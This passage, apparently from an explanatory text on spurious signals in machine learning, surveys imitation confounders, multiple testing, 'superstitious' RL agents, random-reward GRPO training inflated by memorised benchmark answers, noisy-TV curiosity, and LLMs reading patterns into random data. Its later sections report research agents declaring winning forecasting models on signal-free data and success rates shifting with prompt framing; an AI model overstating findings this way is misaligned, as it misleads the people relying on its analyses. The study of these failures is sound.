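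A hidden cause may do no harm while conditions stay the same. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports an experiment in a simulated recommendation system where the expert could see the full context. The imitator achieved the best possible score when conditions matched those in the data, and did worse the more conditions differed from them.

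One way to tell drift from a wrong rule is to start the imitator in a situation from the expert's recordings, such as a pedestrian in the road while the brake light is still off, and check its first action, before drift can build up. If the network does not brake, it has learned the wrong rule. If it brakes but fails after driving for a while, drift is the likelier explanation.

A wrong rule could still come from either limited data or a hidden cause. One way to tell is to have the expert drive while a machine switches the brake light on and off at random. We can then take scenes with the light on that look the same to the imitator, and compare how often the expert brakes in these drives and in the ordinary recordings. If the expert brakes more often in the ordinary recordings, something the picture doesn't show must connect the light with the braking, and more recordings of the same kind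 will not help. If there is no difference, more recordings should help a sufficiently flexible network, provided they include enough of the rare moments when the light doesn't match the right action.

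## Learning from coincidence, random reward and unpredictability

A dashboard brake light misleads an imitator, but it still carries information about the driver. Training can also make a controller depend on signals that have no connection with the task.

### A hundred loose wires

With 50 loose wires in the pump's cabinet, at least one would probably look informative by chance. Suppose there are 100 of them, and the engineers accept any terminal whose match with the demand for water has a p-value of 5% or less. We would expect 100 × 0.05 = 5 terminals to pass. If the wires vary independently, the probability that at least one passes is

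1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

Eight or more terminals pass in about 13% of such searches, so even a count well above five is weak evidence that any terminal is informative. If all the wires pick up the same hum, the expected number of passes is still five, but the terminals pass or fail together, so most searches find nothing and a few find many terminals that appear informative.

A policy can also combine its inputs. If it can use the difference between any two terminals, it has another 4,950 candidates, and about 250 of those should pass as well.

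Statisticians can correct for the number of tests, and the engineers can retest the terminals that passed on new records, where a useless terminal again has only a 5% chance of passing. But retesting is less reliable when the controller's own behavior partly determines what the new data contains.

### Pigeons and bankers

In 1948 the psychologist B. F. Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage where a feeder delivered food at regular intervals, whatever the birds did. Most of the birds developed a ritual, such as turning anticlockwise between feedings. Skinner proposed that food strengthened whatever a bird happened to be doing when the food arrived, so the bird did it more often and was more likely to be doing it at the next delivery. Superstition in this sense is behaviour maintained by rewards that coincide with it but that it did not cause.

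John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag challenged this explanation in 1971, after repeating the experiment and recording what the birds did throughout each interval. If accidental rewards had shaped the behavior, different birds should have developed different habits, but most of the pigeons ended up pecking as feeding time approached. Other activities tended to come earlier in the interval. The timing of the food and the way pigeons naturally prepare to eat seemed to explain more of the behavior than coincidence did.

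A similar doubt applies to a result in Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), *"Superstition" in the Network*. They trained agents on a small video game called Invest. The player collects a few coins and can give points to three bankers by walking into them. A banker takes the points, disappears and later returns more. The green banker turns 3 points into 5 after 30 ticks of the game clock, the red one turns 7 into 15 after 60, and the blue one turns 5 into 10 after 90.

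Untrained agents bumped into all three bankers and scored fairly well. They then learned during training to avoid the bankers, because each investment brings an immediate loss. They gave up the blue banker first, then the red and finally the green. Later they went back to the green banker, and all five training runs ended with the same routine. The agent collects the coins, invests with the green banker, runs to a corner on the far right, waits until the banker returns, and runs back to invest again. Some agents always used the top corner and others the bottom.

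The trip doesn't affect the payout, and it delays the next investment. Bontrager and colleagues call it a superstition. They assume that an agent wandered off after investing, was in the corner when the points arrived, and then had little reason to change its routine. The agents scored 69.6 on average. Of six planning programs that could simulate the game's next moves, the best scored 190 and the other five scored below 18.

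But the researchers noticed that the walk to the corner also takes about as long as the green banker's payout, so the agent's position could serve as a clock. The banker's absence shows that an investment is outstanding but not how long ago the agent made it. Walking makes each step of the wait look different, whereas the steps look much alike if the agent stands still. This should make it easier for the training algorithm to connect the payout with the investment.

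The evidence slightly favours the clock. The choice of corner varied between runs, as an accident would, but the length of the walk did not. A clock would also explain why the agents ignored the red banker, which has a better payout but takes 60 ticks. Bontrager and colleagues suggest that on a larger board the agents might have found a place far enough away to learn the other delays too. However, the green banker has the shortest delay, so it is the easiest to learn about with or without a clock.

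Training new agents with a visible countdown to the payout could test this. If the walk is only a way to time the payout, they should wait beside the banker. If it is a superstition, some should still go to a corner. Both explanations may be partly right: the agent may have first settled on the corner by accident, then kept going there because the walk helped it time the payout. In that case, reaching the corner would not cause the payout, but it would reliably indicate that the money is nearly due as long as the delay stays at 30 ticks.

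### Rewards decided by coin toss

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward that, unlike the banker's payout, did not depend on what the agent had done. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, on a large set of problems. Normally a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones, but here a virtual coin toss decided whether an answer earned a reward.

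The model initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard test of 500 problems. Random rewards raised its score by 21.4 percentage points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Rewarding answers that matched a wrong solution raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding any answer placed in a box, right or wrong, raised it by 13.8. The probability of a random reward mattered little. Even rewarding one answer in a thousand eventually raised the score, though never giving a reward had no effect.

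The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), makes this result especially odd. GRPO has the model write a group of answers to each question and assigns each answer an "advantage".

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where r_i is its reward, 1 or 0. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Under random rewards, a correct answer is just as likely to have a negative advantage as a positive one, so its expected advantage is zero. It doesn't help if most of the rewarded answers happen to be correct, because then most of the penalised answers are correct too.

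Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, express the usefulness of a reward as

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of correct answers not rewarded)

J is 1 for a perfect checker and 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for a coin toss, for which the theory predicts aimless drift instead of learning. Training tolerates a lot of noise as long as J stays above zero. In one reported experiment, a general-purpose Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards, but it learned nothing when 50% were reversed.

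*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that random rewards cannot pass on any information about which answers are correct. If the answer key were replaced with a different one, every reward and every update would be the same, because the coin tosses do not depend on the key. Any improvement must therefore come from what the model already contains and from the wording of the questions.

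### How a model changes without being told anything

Random rewards still change the model when the expected advantage is zero. In each group, some answers get higher rewards by chance, and the update makes those answers more likely, so the model's habits drift. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) analyse this effect for a choice between two options in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their simplified version of the update, random rewards tend to make the choice more one-sided if the likelier option starts with a probability below 82.4%, and more even if it starts above that.

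Changing a model's habits can raise or lower its accuracy, depending on the habit. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model could not run the code and wrote a predicted output instead. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. By the end of training with random rewards, up to 95.6% of answers contained code. If both kinds of answer had stayed as accurate as before, this shift alone would have raised the score to about 59.5%, accounting for nearly half of the total gain.

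Shao and colleagues also changed the habit directly by forcing every answer to begin with a sentence announcing the use of Python. This raised the untrained model's score to 64.4% but lowered the scores of most other models. One version of OLMo2, an openly documented model, already wrote code in 98% of its answers. Only 21% of those answers were right, compared with 40% of its answers without code, so strengthening the habit could only lower its accuracy. Random and incorrect rewards generally failed to help the OLMo and Llama models, and sometimes made them worse.

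Code is only part of the explanation. When the researchers rewarded answers that matched a wrong solution and contained no Python, the model still made its full gain on MATH-500 but only part of its gain on harder tests. None of this explains why drift should strengthen a useful habit in run after run rather than weakening it in half of them.

### Clipping in the update rule

Shao and colleagues propose that clipping, a safety feature of GRPO, biases the drift. A language model writes its answers in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and clipping limits how far one round of training can change each token's probability. Once a token's probability is above 1.2 times its old value, further rewards have no effect on that token, and once it is below 0.8 times its old value, further penalties have no effect.

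For a token with a probability of 0.5, clipping sets limits at 0.4 and 0.6. If the probability rises above 0.6, only penalties still affect it, and they lower it. If it falls below 0.4, only rewards still affect it, and they raise it. The two effects balance. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, compare this with a token whose probability is 0.85. Its lower limit is 0.68 and works as before, but its upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore helps reverse a fall in this token's probability but never limits a rise. On average, what the model already tends to write becomes more likely.

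Shao and colleagues tested the role of clipping by switching it off in three ways. Random rewards then produced no consistent gain in 650 steps, though individual runs varied widely and some improved by luck. The 2025 version of *Spurious Rewards* left the exact mechanism to future work, while the 2026 version presents clipping as the explanation.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same settings and found nearly the opposite. Their runs without clipping often improved, while runs with clipping could get worse. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes, and concluded that clipping supplies no useful learning signal.

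The calculation is weaker evidence than the repeated runs. The ordinary part of the update has no preferred direction, so n updates move the model only about √n times as far as one does. A correction that always pushed the same way would move it n times as far. If the ordinary part is 17 times as large as the correction in each update, the correction would catch up after about 300 updates, which is how long the original training lasted. But models also improved with clipping switched off, so the gains do not seem to require clipping, though it may bias the drift in some runs.

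### Answers the model had already seen

Clipping could explain how training strengthens a habit, but not why the habit leads to correct answers. Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. The figures for a Llama model were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the questions word for word and answered 2% correctly.

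They then generated arithmetic problems at random, so that no model could have seen them, and trained Qwen on 700 of them. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. This test is not a perfect match for MATH-500, because long calculations with decimal answers require different skills from word problems. But the results of the original experiments also suggest some memorisation. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct ones 15.3. On the 2025 edition, written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the others changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each edition has only 30 questions, so these figures are rough.

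Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the memorised answers inside the network. After training on incorrect rewards, the answers to MATH-500 problems became more predictable to the model, while the text as a whole, including the questions, became less so. This is what one would expect if the model were retrieving answers instead of working them out. The researchers also copied internal activity from a model trained this way into the original model, one layer at a time. Copying activity in the layers up to the 20th recovered many of the new correct answers, while copying it in later layers recovered far fewer. In a Llama model, the same procedure recovered very few. The researchers could also raise or lower Qwen's performance on the contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in the layers they had identified.

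The starting score was probably too low as well. The 49.4% came from a test with the model's official instructions, and Wu and colleagues found that the original model did much better without the standard chat format. Much of the apparent gain only brought the trained model up to that level. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the team behind the original result, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model claimed to reason better should at least outperform the untrained model given a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no training.

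There is good evidence that a large part of the gain on MATH-500 came from recalling memorised answers and recovering from a poor prompt. This does not show that random rewards work only through memorised answers.

### The strength of the starting model

Chen and colleagues found gains outside the Qwen-Math family. With clipping off, a Llama model trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, but collapsed about 50 steps later. With clipping on, it improved without collapsing. A smaller Qwen-Math model, whose training data may also have included the test, did not make comparable gains. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model's strength matters more than contamination. But this comparison doesn't rule out contamination, because they report signs that the training data of both the original Llama and the stronger model included MATH-500.

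Their explanation is that random rewards do less damage to a model that is usually right. Suppose c of the G answers in a group are correct. Compared with accurate rewards, coin tosses deprive the correct answers of an average of

c × (G − c) / G

units of encouragement. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 units if 8 are correct and 3 units if 12 are. But accurate rewards would have supplied exactly these amounts, so the average push towards correct answers is zero in both cases. The formula helps to explain why stronger models fluctuate less under random rewards, but it does not explain why they improve.

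Mao and colleagues tested the idea on OLMo-2, whose developers published copies from many points in its training. They used newly generated arithmetic word problems, so memorised answers cannot explain the results. They compared a copy from the end of general training with one from slightly later, after the developers began adding selected high-quality material. Each copy wrote a set of answers, the researchers assigned random rewards, and both copies then trained on both sets. Within each set, the two copies received the same answers and rewards, 16 times over.

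| Copy that wrote the answers | Copy that learned from them | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later copy gained more from the same material, so the gain depends on the learner as well as on the quality of the answers. The earlier copy could still learn the task, since correct rewards raised its accuracy by an average of 79.5 points.

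In another experiment, the researchers replaced every training question with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, one copy's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, the score stayed between 14.5% and 23% in all 32 runs. The model cannot have learned any solutions in either case, because there were no problems to solve. Apparently, the instruction made the model produce its usual mathematical behaviour, and random updates sometimes made that behaviour more dependable. Mao and colleagues accept that the change may be shallow. For example, the model may have become more reliable at writing out answers it could already reach.

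The highest scores need careful reading because, like the best of 100 loose wires, they were picked from many tries. A rise from 13.5% to 80% is much too large to be measurement error, so that model really did improve, but it was by chance that this happened in that particular run. Anyone who picks the best run by its test score is using the answer key, even though the rewards were random. Averages better show what random rewards do. Across twelve copies of OLMo-2 from the later stage of its training, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points for only three of them.

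The three explanations are partly compatible. Random rewards make a model's habits drift, clipping may shift that drift towards habits that are already strong, and the model's earlier training determines what those habits are. For Qwen on MATH-500, these habits included recalling the answers. A team that tests a new reward only on Qwen could therefore credit it with an improvement that random rewards would also have produced. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends including random rewards as a routine comparison.

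### The noisy television

So far the noise has entered by accident, or because researchers put it there. Some agents seek it out. In many tasks reward is so rare that an agent would almost never find it by trying actions at random, so engineers add a reward for curiosity. A second network predicts what the agent will observe next, and the agent earns more when the prediction is worse:

curiosity reward = ‖predicted next observation − actual next observation‖²

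The double bars mean we square the difference for each number in the observation and add up the results. In an ordinary room, the predictions improve, the reward shrinks and the agent moves on. In the noisy-TV problem, the room contains a television that shows a random picture whenever the agent presses a button. The predictions never become accurate, so the agent can keep pressing the button forever.

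For a single number, the average error has two parts:

expected squared error = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance of the outcome

Learning can remove prediction error that comes from ignorance, but not error that comes from randomness. Suppose a controller's reward is its squared prediction error, and each press of a button turns a one-pixel television black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. The best prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so every press gives a reward of 0.25. Suppose also that a new corridor gives a reward of 1 on the first visit, and that the reward halves on each later visit. By the fourth visit the corridor gives less than the television, and its total reward never exceeds 2. The television's total reaches 2 after eight presses and keeps growing.

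Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, describe a remedy that trains five predictors instead of one and rewards the agent where they disagree. In a new corridor the predictions differ, which indicates that there is something to learn. In front of the television, all five learn to predict 0.5. Each prediction is still wrong every time, but the reward disappears because they agree. An earlier method, Plan2Explore, also rewarded disagreement between predictors.

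What CIG (conditional information gain) adds is a discount for repetition. The agent plans by imagining about 15 steps ahead, and Plan2Explore scores each step separately, so a plan can collect the full reward again and again for visiting the same uncertain junction. The new reward for step t is

r_t = log(D_t + N − R_t)

where D_t is the disagreement at that step, N is a constant that reflects the predictors' ordinary level of error, and R_t is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps in the plan already cover. For example, let D_t be 4 and N be 1. If the step has nothing in common with earlier ones, R_t is 0 and the reward is log 5, or 1.61. If it exactly repeats one earlier step, R_t is 4²/(4 + 1) = 3.2 and the reward falls to log 1.8, or 0.59.

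Joseph and colleagues compared CIG with six other methods on twelve tasks, five of which included a source of noise that responded to the agent's actions. Three of the noisy tasks were small grid worlds with rooms, keys and obstacles. CIG and Plan2Explore continued to solve these, and CIG succeeded more often on all three. The other five methods dropped to almost no successes, including one that had succeeded about twice as often as CIG on one of these mazes without noise. In a noisy maze explored by a simulated four-legged robot, CIG covered nearly as much ground as it did without the noise.

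CIG resists noise because it uses disagreement between predictors, as Plan2Explore does. The discount mainly makes exploration more efficient. On one noise-free grid task, CIG had about ten times as many successes as Plan2Explore. But on a noisy button puzzle, a method that combines Plan2Explore with a bonus for variety explored more than CIG, and the researchers have no clear explanation. They tested CIG only with short imagined plans, and it could need too much computation for plans of several hundred steps.

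The predictors can also agree about a source that isn't random, because their agreement shows only that they no longer learn different things from it. If the pump's undocumented terminal reported the flow of water in a code that none of the five networks could decipher, they would all predict the average voltage, and a curious controller would ignore the terminal as it would a noisy television.

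## Language models that find patterns in random data

Researchers usually have to work out from a controller's behaviour what it has learned to rely on, but they can show a language model some data and ask what pattern the data contain. The answer is a written interpretation of the signal, which anyone can check against the data.

A false reading of this kind differs from a hallucination, in which a model gets an individual fact wrong. Suppose a model receives a log of the pump's voltage. If it reports 5 volts at noon when the log has 3, it has hallucinated. If it quotes every voltage correctly but wrongly adds that the voltage always rises before a surge in demand, only the relationship is false. The needless web searches differed from both because training had linked a cue to an action, and the model never had to describe the connection.

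### Rules for random numbers

In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 the first five numbers of each of 724 series and asked them to explain the regularity in one sentence. Some series followed a simple rule, some followed one except for a single number that was off by one, and some were random. An answer was acceptable if it fitted all five numbers. For series without a clean rule, "random" was also acceptable.

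| Type of series | Example | Acceptable answers | Acceptable answers when the prompt allows "random" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Geometric | 3, −6, 12, −24, 48 | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| Steadily growing differences | 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| Arithmetic, one number off | 8, 10, 10, 11, 12 | 41.7% | 53.8% |
| Geometric, one number off | 3, −6, 11, −24, 48 | 34.1% | 44.7% |
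| Growing differences, one number off | 4, 8, 11, 16, 22 | 41.8% | 51.8% |
| Random but always rising | 17, 25, 33, 43, 50 | 35.4% | 56.4% |
| Random | 54, 1, 78, 7, 49 | 26.8% | 78.0% |

Many of the wrong answers fail on simple arithmetic. For 54, 74, 24, 5, 23, o3 proposed reversing the digits of each number and then alternately adding and subtracting 29. The first step works, since 45 + 29 = 74, but the second gives 47 − 29 = 18 instead of 24.

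The 26.8% for random series overstates how often the models recognized randomness. They called the series random in only 12.8% of cases, and in the other 14% they gave rules that happened to fit. In a pilot test with the series 85, 1, 3, 34, 1, o3 found such a rule. The second number, 1, is the greatest common divisor of 8 and 5, and the third, 3, is their difference. The fourth, 34, starts with that 3 and ends with 4, the sum of the digits of 13 (8 + 5). The fifth, 1, is the greatest common divisor of 3 and 4. The researchers accepted this answer because it contradicts none of the numbers, but it would almost certainly fail on the sixth. A search through enough candidate rules will find one that fits by chance, as with the hundred loose wires.

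One weakness of the study is that o3 graded all 3,620 answers, including its own. In the pilot, its grades matched the researchers' on 17 of 21 answers, and only one of the four disagreements was about whether an answer was acceptable. The researchers picked o3 because it did best on those same 21 answers, so its real accuracy is probably somewhat lower. This probably matters little because the gap between arithmetic and random series is over 70 percentage points.

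When o3 graded its own 100 answers on random series, it rejected 48. Ishikawa and colleagues conclude that o3 had stated rules it could identify as wrong. This is plausible, but the grading prompt described how each series had been generated, which was information o3 didn't have when it answered.

The wording of the question matters more. "Please explain the regularity" implies that there is one, so a false rule may just be an attempt to comply. When the prompt explicitly allowed "random" as an answer, four of the models gave acceptable answers for an average of 90% of the random series, while Gemini stayed at about 30%. The models still got every arithmetic series right, so they hadn't started calling everything random. For most of them, the wording of the question largely caused the false rules for plainly random numbers.

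Permission helped less when the numbers looked orderly. It raised GPT-4.1's score from 8% to 83% on random series, but only from 7% to 46% on random series that always rise. The figures for series with one number off are harder to interpret. Calling 1, 9, 17, 25, 32 random counts as acceptable, but saying that it goes up by eight counts as an error because the last number should then be 33. Many people would find the second answer more informative.

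### Treatments that make no difference

A rating scale that includes zero does not presuppose an effect. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 lists of patients who recovered equally often with and without a treatment. Three models rated the treatment's effectiveness on a scale where 0 meant it did not work, 50 quite effective and 100 totally effective. The median rating was 75 for GPT-4o-mini and 50 for both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o-mini never answered 0, and Gemini, which did so most often, gave that answer only about a fifth of the time.

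Carro and colleagues count any rating above 0 as an illusion. This is strict, because with only 20 to 100 patients per list, a careful reader might not rule out a small benefit. For example, if 50 treated and 50 untreated patients both recover at a rate of 40%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −19 to +19 percentage points. But the best estimate is no benefit, and a rating of 75 is far from that. Background knowledge about real drugs doesn't explain the ratings either, because the models rated invented treatments slightly higher, if anything.

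A bigger gap is that none of the lists described a treatment that worked. The models might have ignored the data and given similar ratings whatever the numbers were, rather than seeing a pattern. The researchers also suggest that models may avoid the ends of a scale.

### Two groups with equal records

Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, compared nine models with about 100 people on each of three tasks. They define illusory pattern perception by a score:

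score = perceived strength of a relation − strength that the evidence supports

Neither term is directly observable, so in practice they subtract a neutral value from the response.

In one task, the model reads 39 reports about animals from two communities and chooses a teammate from one of them. The larger community has 18 good reports and 8 bad ones, and the smaller has 9 and 4, so the proportions are identical. In another, it chooses which of two companies to invest in, one with 16 good and 8 bad reports and the other with 8 and 4. Mai and colleagues treat choosing the option with fewer reports 50% of the time as neutral.

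The remaining task is to rate how likely it is that two events are connected, from 1 (not at all) through 4 (uncertain) to 7 (a great deal). In one story, emails between an employee's boss and a coworker surge the day before the employee is refused a promotion. In the other, the owners of three rival construction companies have recently stayed at the same bed and breakfast, and later all three raise their prices.

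| Response | Neutral value | People | Average of nine models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the smaller community | 50% | 46% | 15% | 12% |
| Chose the company with fewer reports | 50% | 40% | 31% | 43% |
| Average rating of the connection | 4 | 4.34 | 5.37 | 6.24 |

Asking the models to think step by step reduced the differences from people but did not remove them.

### Is 50% the right baseline?

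The neutral value of 50% assumes that equal proportions give no reason to prefer either group. But 18 good reports out of 26 are stronger evidence of a good community than 9 out of 13. Suppose that before reading anything, we consider every possible share of good behaviour equally likely (a uniform prior). The best estimate of a group's share is then

(good reports + 1) / (all reports + 2)

This gives 19/28 = 0.679 for the larger community and 10/15 = 0.667 for the smaller. For the companies, the estimates are 0.654 and 0.643. In *The Rationality of Illusory Correlation*, Costello and Watts (2019) made a similar objection to decades of experiments on people, arguing that it is wrong to treat such associations as fundamentally irrational.

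The difference is tiny, because under this prior the larger community has only about a 52% chance of being the better one. But people can't express a slight preference in a forced choice, so someone who always acts on the best estimate will choose the larger community every time. By that standard, the models' 15% is closer to the right answer than the people's 46%. The main result therefore doesn't show that models find a relation that isn't there.

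Mai and colleagues also ran a version in which the larger group had a slightly worse record, with 16 good reports and 8 bad, compared with 9 good and 4 bad for the smaller group. Under a uniform prior, the smaller community now rates higher, 0.667 to 0.654, as does the company with fewer reports, 0.643 to 0.625. Yet in seven of eight combinations of model and task, the models significantly preferred the option with more reports.

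This result holds under the uniform prior, but a slightly stronger prior could explain it. The uniform prior amounts to adding one imaginary good report and one bad one to each group's record. If we expect most communities to be mixed and so add three of each, the larger community is ahead again, 0.633 to 0.632. For the companies, the same change takes just over four of each.

Comparing two of the experiments makes the preference for the larger community harder to explain as a response to quality. In another control, both communities had 13 reports, with 9 good ones for one community and 7 for the other. The estimates are 0.667 and 0.533, a gap 11 times as large as the one in the original task, so a chooser who responds to quality should have a stronger preference here. But GPT-4o chose the better community only 70% of the time, whereas it chose the larger one in the original task 95% of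 the time. For GPT-5.2 the figures were 71% and 88%. The Llama and Qwen models showed the same pattern, but the differences were small enough to be chance. A stronger prior doesn't explain the results unless it adds more than 52 imaginary reports of each kind, which would far outnumber the real ones.

In the community task, the two GPT models seem to give too much weight to the number of reports, but the company task shows no such consistent pattern. Part of the effect may also come from fixed preferences for particular animals or names, since GPT-4o chose one of two communities with equal records 63% of the time. A model might also choose the larger community because more is known about it, without associating it with good behaviour. Asking the models to estimate the share of good behaviour in each community would separate these possibilities.

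The neutral value of 4 for connected events is also doubtful, because many people would suspect a cartel if three rivals met and then all raised their prices. The comparison with people doesn't depend on the neutral value, but it doesn't show whether people or the models are right. The controls are more useful. When the order of events made a connection unlikely, the average ratings of four models fell to between 2.55 and 2.67, so the models do respond to evidence. When records directly confirmed the connection, GPT-5.2 gave 6.98, only 0.74 more than for the ambiguous stories. The scale stops at 7, which compresses the difference, but GPT-5.2 still rated a connection "very likely" when the story gave only grounds for suspicion.

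### Reducing the effect

Mai and colleagues reduced these responses in three open models with a reminder. For the two choice tasks, they told the models to go by the proportion of good reports and that the totals were irrelevant. The rate of choosing the smaller community rose from 17% to 25% in Llama, from 28% to 50% in a DeepSeek model and from 11% to 24% in Gemma. This is weak evidence that the reminder corrected a mistake, because it prescribes how to choose and the totals are not quite irrelevant. They used a fairer reminder for the stories, asking the models for alternative explanations and evidence on both sides, and ratings fell by 17% to 26%.

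The researchers then tried to produce the same change from inside. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, and found the ten features that the reminder had changed most. Without giving the reminder, they added those changes to the model's activity while it wrote:

new activity = old activity + α × Σ (change in feature k × direction of feature k)

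where α is a small constant. The smaller community's share rose to 35% in Llama, 57% in DeepSeek and 32% in Gemma, and Llama's average rating of the stories fell from 5.94 to 4.48.

It is less clear that these ten features cause the illusion. Shifting ten randomly chosen features, each by the amount the reminder had changed it, raised Llama's figure to 29%, two thirds of the full effect. A random direction of equal strength had no effect. The reminder's influence therefore seems to be spread over many features. Moving a model towards 50% may also make it less decided rather than more accurate.

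### Agents that analyse data

Newer models also find signals in noise when they can run their own analysis. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave four agents 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors. Each agent wrote and ran code, built a forecasting model, and said whether it would beat the historical average. The instructions allowed agents to answer that nothing would beat it.

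In 110 datasets the returns contained no signal. Agents still reported a winning model in 34% of them with Claude Opus 5.5, 16% with GPT-6.1 Sol, 44% with GPT-6.1 Terra and 35% with Qwen3-32B. A standard statistical test, corrected for the number of predictors, found a significant predictor in 8%. The datasets happened to contain somewhat more chance patterns than expected, which affected the standard test as well as the agents. In 51% of the 80 datasets that Liu checked for this, at least one predictor looked significant on its own, compared with 39% in a much larger simulation.

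Opus and Terra detected a weak but real predictor more often than the test did, but they also accepted weaker evidence. When Liu loosened the test until it produced as many false alarms as each agent, none of the three commercial agents was clearly better than the test at detecting the predictor, and Qwen was worse.

Liu then told the commercial agents to report success only if they would reject the hypothesis that there was no signal at the 5% level, after accounting for everything they had tried. The table compares these runs with runs without the rule, which Liu repeated for the two GPT models.

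| | False alarms without the rule | False alarms with the rule | Real signals found without the rule | Real signals found with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

One sentence nearly eliminated the false alarms, much as permission to answer "random" did for the number series, but for Sol and Terra it also eliminated most of the discoveries. Other sentences can make reports of success more common. On a separate group of datasets, Opus reported success 46% of the time with neutral instructions, 61% when told that earlier research indicated a real signal, and 32% when told that success was very unlikely.

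In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) investigated how such errors happen. They shuffled every column of 11 real datasets, which destroys any relationship between the columns, and had GPT-5.2-Codex answer a yes-or-no question about each dataset. The model sometimes still gave a strong yes. In the analyses they inspected, the agent had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. Asking for a measure of confidence didn't help much. A supervising agent estimated how often a repeat analysis would give a more positive answer, and on shuffled data its estimates had a correlation of only 0.18 with the actual results.

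### From a false reading to an action

A false description does harm mainly when somebody acts on it. The agents never traded on their findings, but Liu calculated how a forecaster would do by using an agent's model whenever the agent endorsed it and the historical average otherwise. On data without a signal, this forecaster would have done worse on average than one who always used the historical average, for all four agents.

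Some evidence suggests that models act on the beliefs they state. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that the beliefs models stated during a series of experiments agreed well with the options they chose next, and that the models over-reacted to new data. Those data contained real signals, so the result doesn't show what a model does after misreading noise.

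Chance rewards can also influence a model's choices without any description. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model chose repeatedly between two options that each gave a reward about a quarter of the time. The models almost always started with the first option, and early rewards made them more likely to stay with it. People divided their choices about evenly. The models' behavior resembles Skinner's account of his pigeons, but it need not reflect a false belief, because staying with one option loses nothing when both are equally rewarding.

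Agents that receive bad information from a tool can do worse than agents that receive none. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer questions by searching an encyclopedia. It scored 65.8 out of 100 with normal search results, 52.7 when the search returned no evidence, and 2.8 when every search returned a paragraph from the wrong page. The last score overstates how readily GPT-4o relied on what it read, because it used an average of 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps and many runs may have ended while it was still searching. In a clearer test, a small Qwen model solved 83% of word problems with a working calculator, 52% when the calculator returned nothing, and 14% when its results were off by about a tenth. On the search task, Qwen runs with more hedging in the first step were more likely to fail.

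The calculator's output was false, whereas the random number series contained no information. None of these experiments tested whether a model that describes a pattern in random data then acts on that description and performs measurably worse as a result.

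## Testing a signal by intervening

A log, or a model's interpretation of one, doesn't establish what would happen if somebody intervened. An experiment can, but it has to fit the question. Testing whether an agent's actions affect a signal doesn't show whether the signal should affect the agent's actions. For example, a driver should stop at a red light even though the driver can't control it.

In *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, Pendharkar (2026) combines these two properties to get four kinds of signal. The water pump can provide an example of each.

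| | The pump's speed affects it | The pump's speed does not affect it |
|---|---|---|
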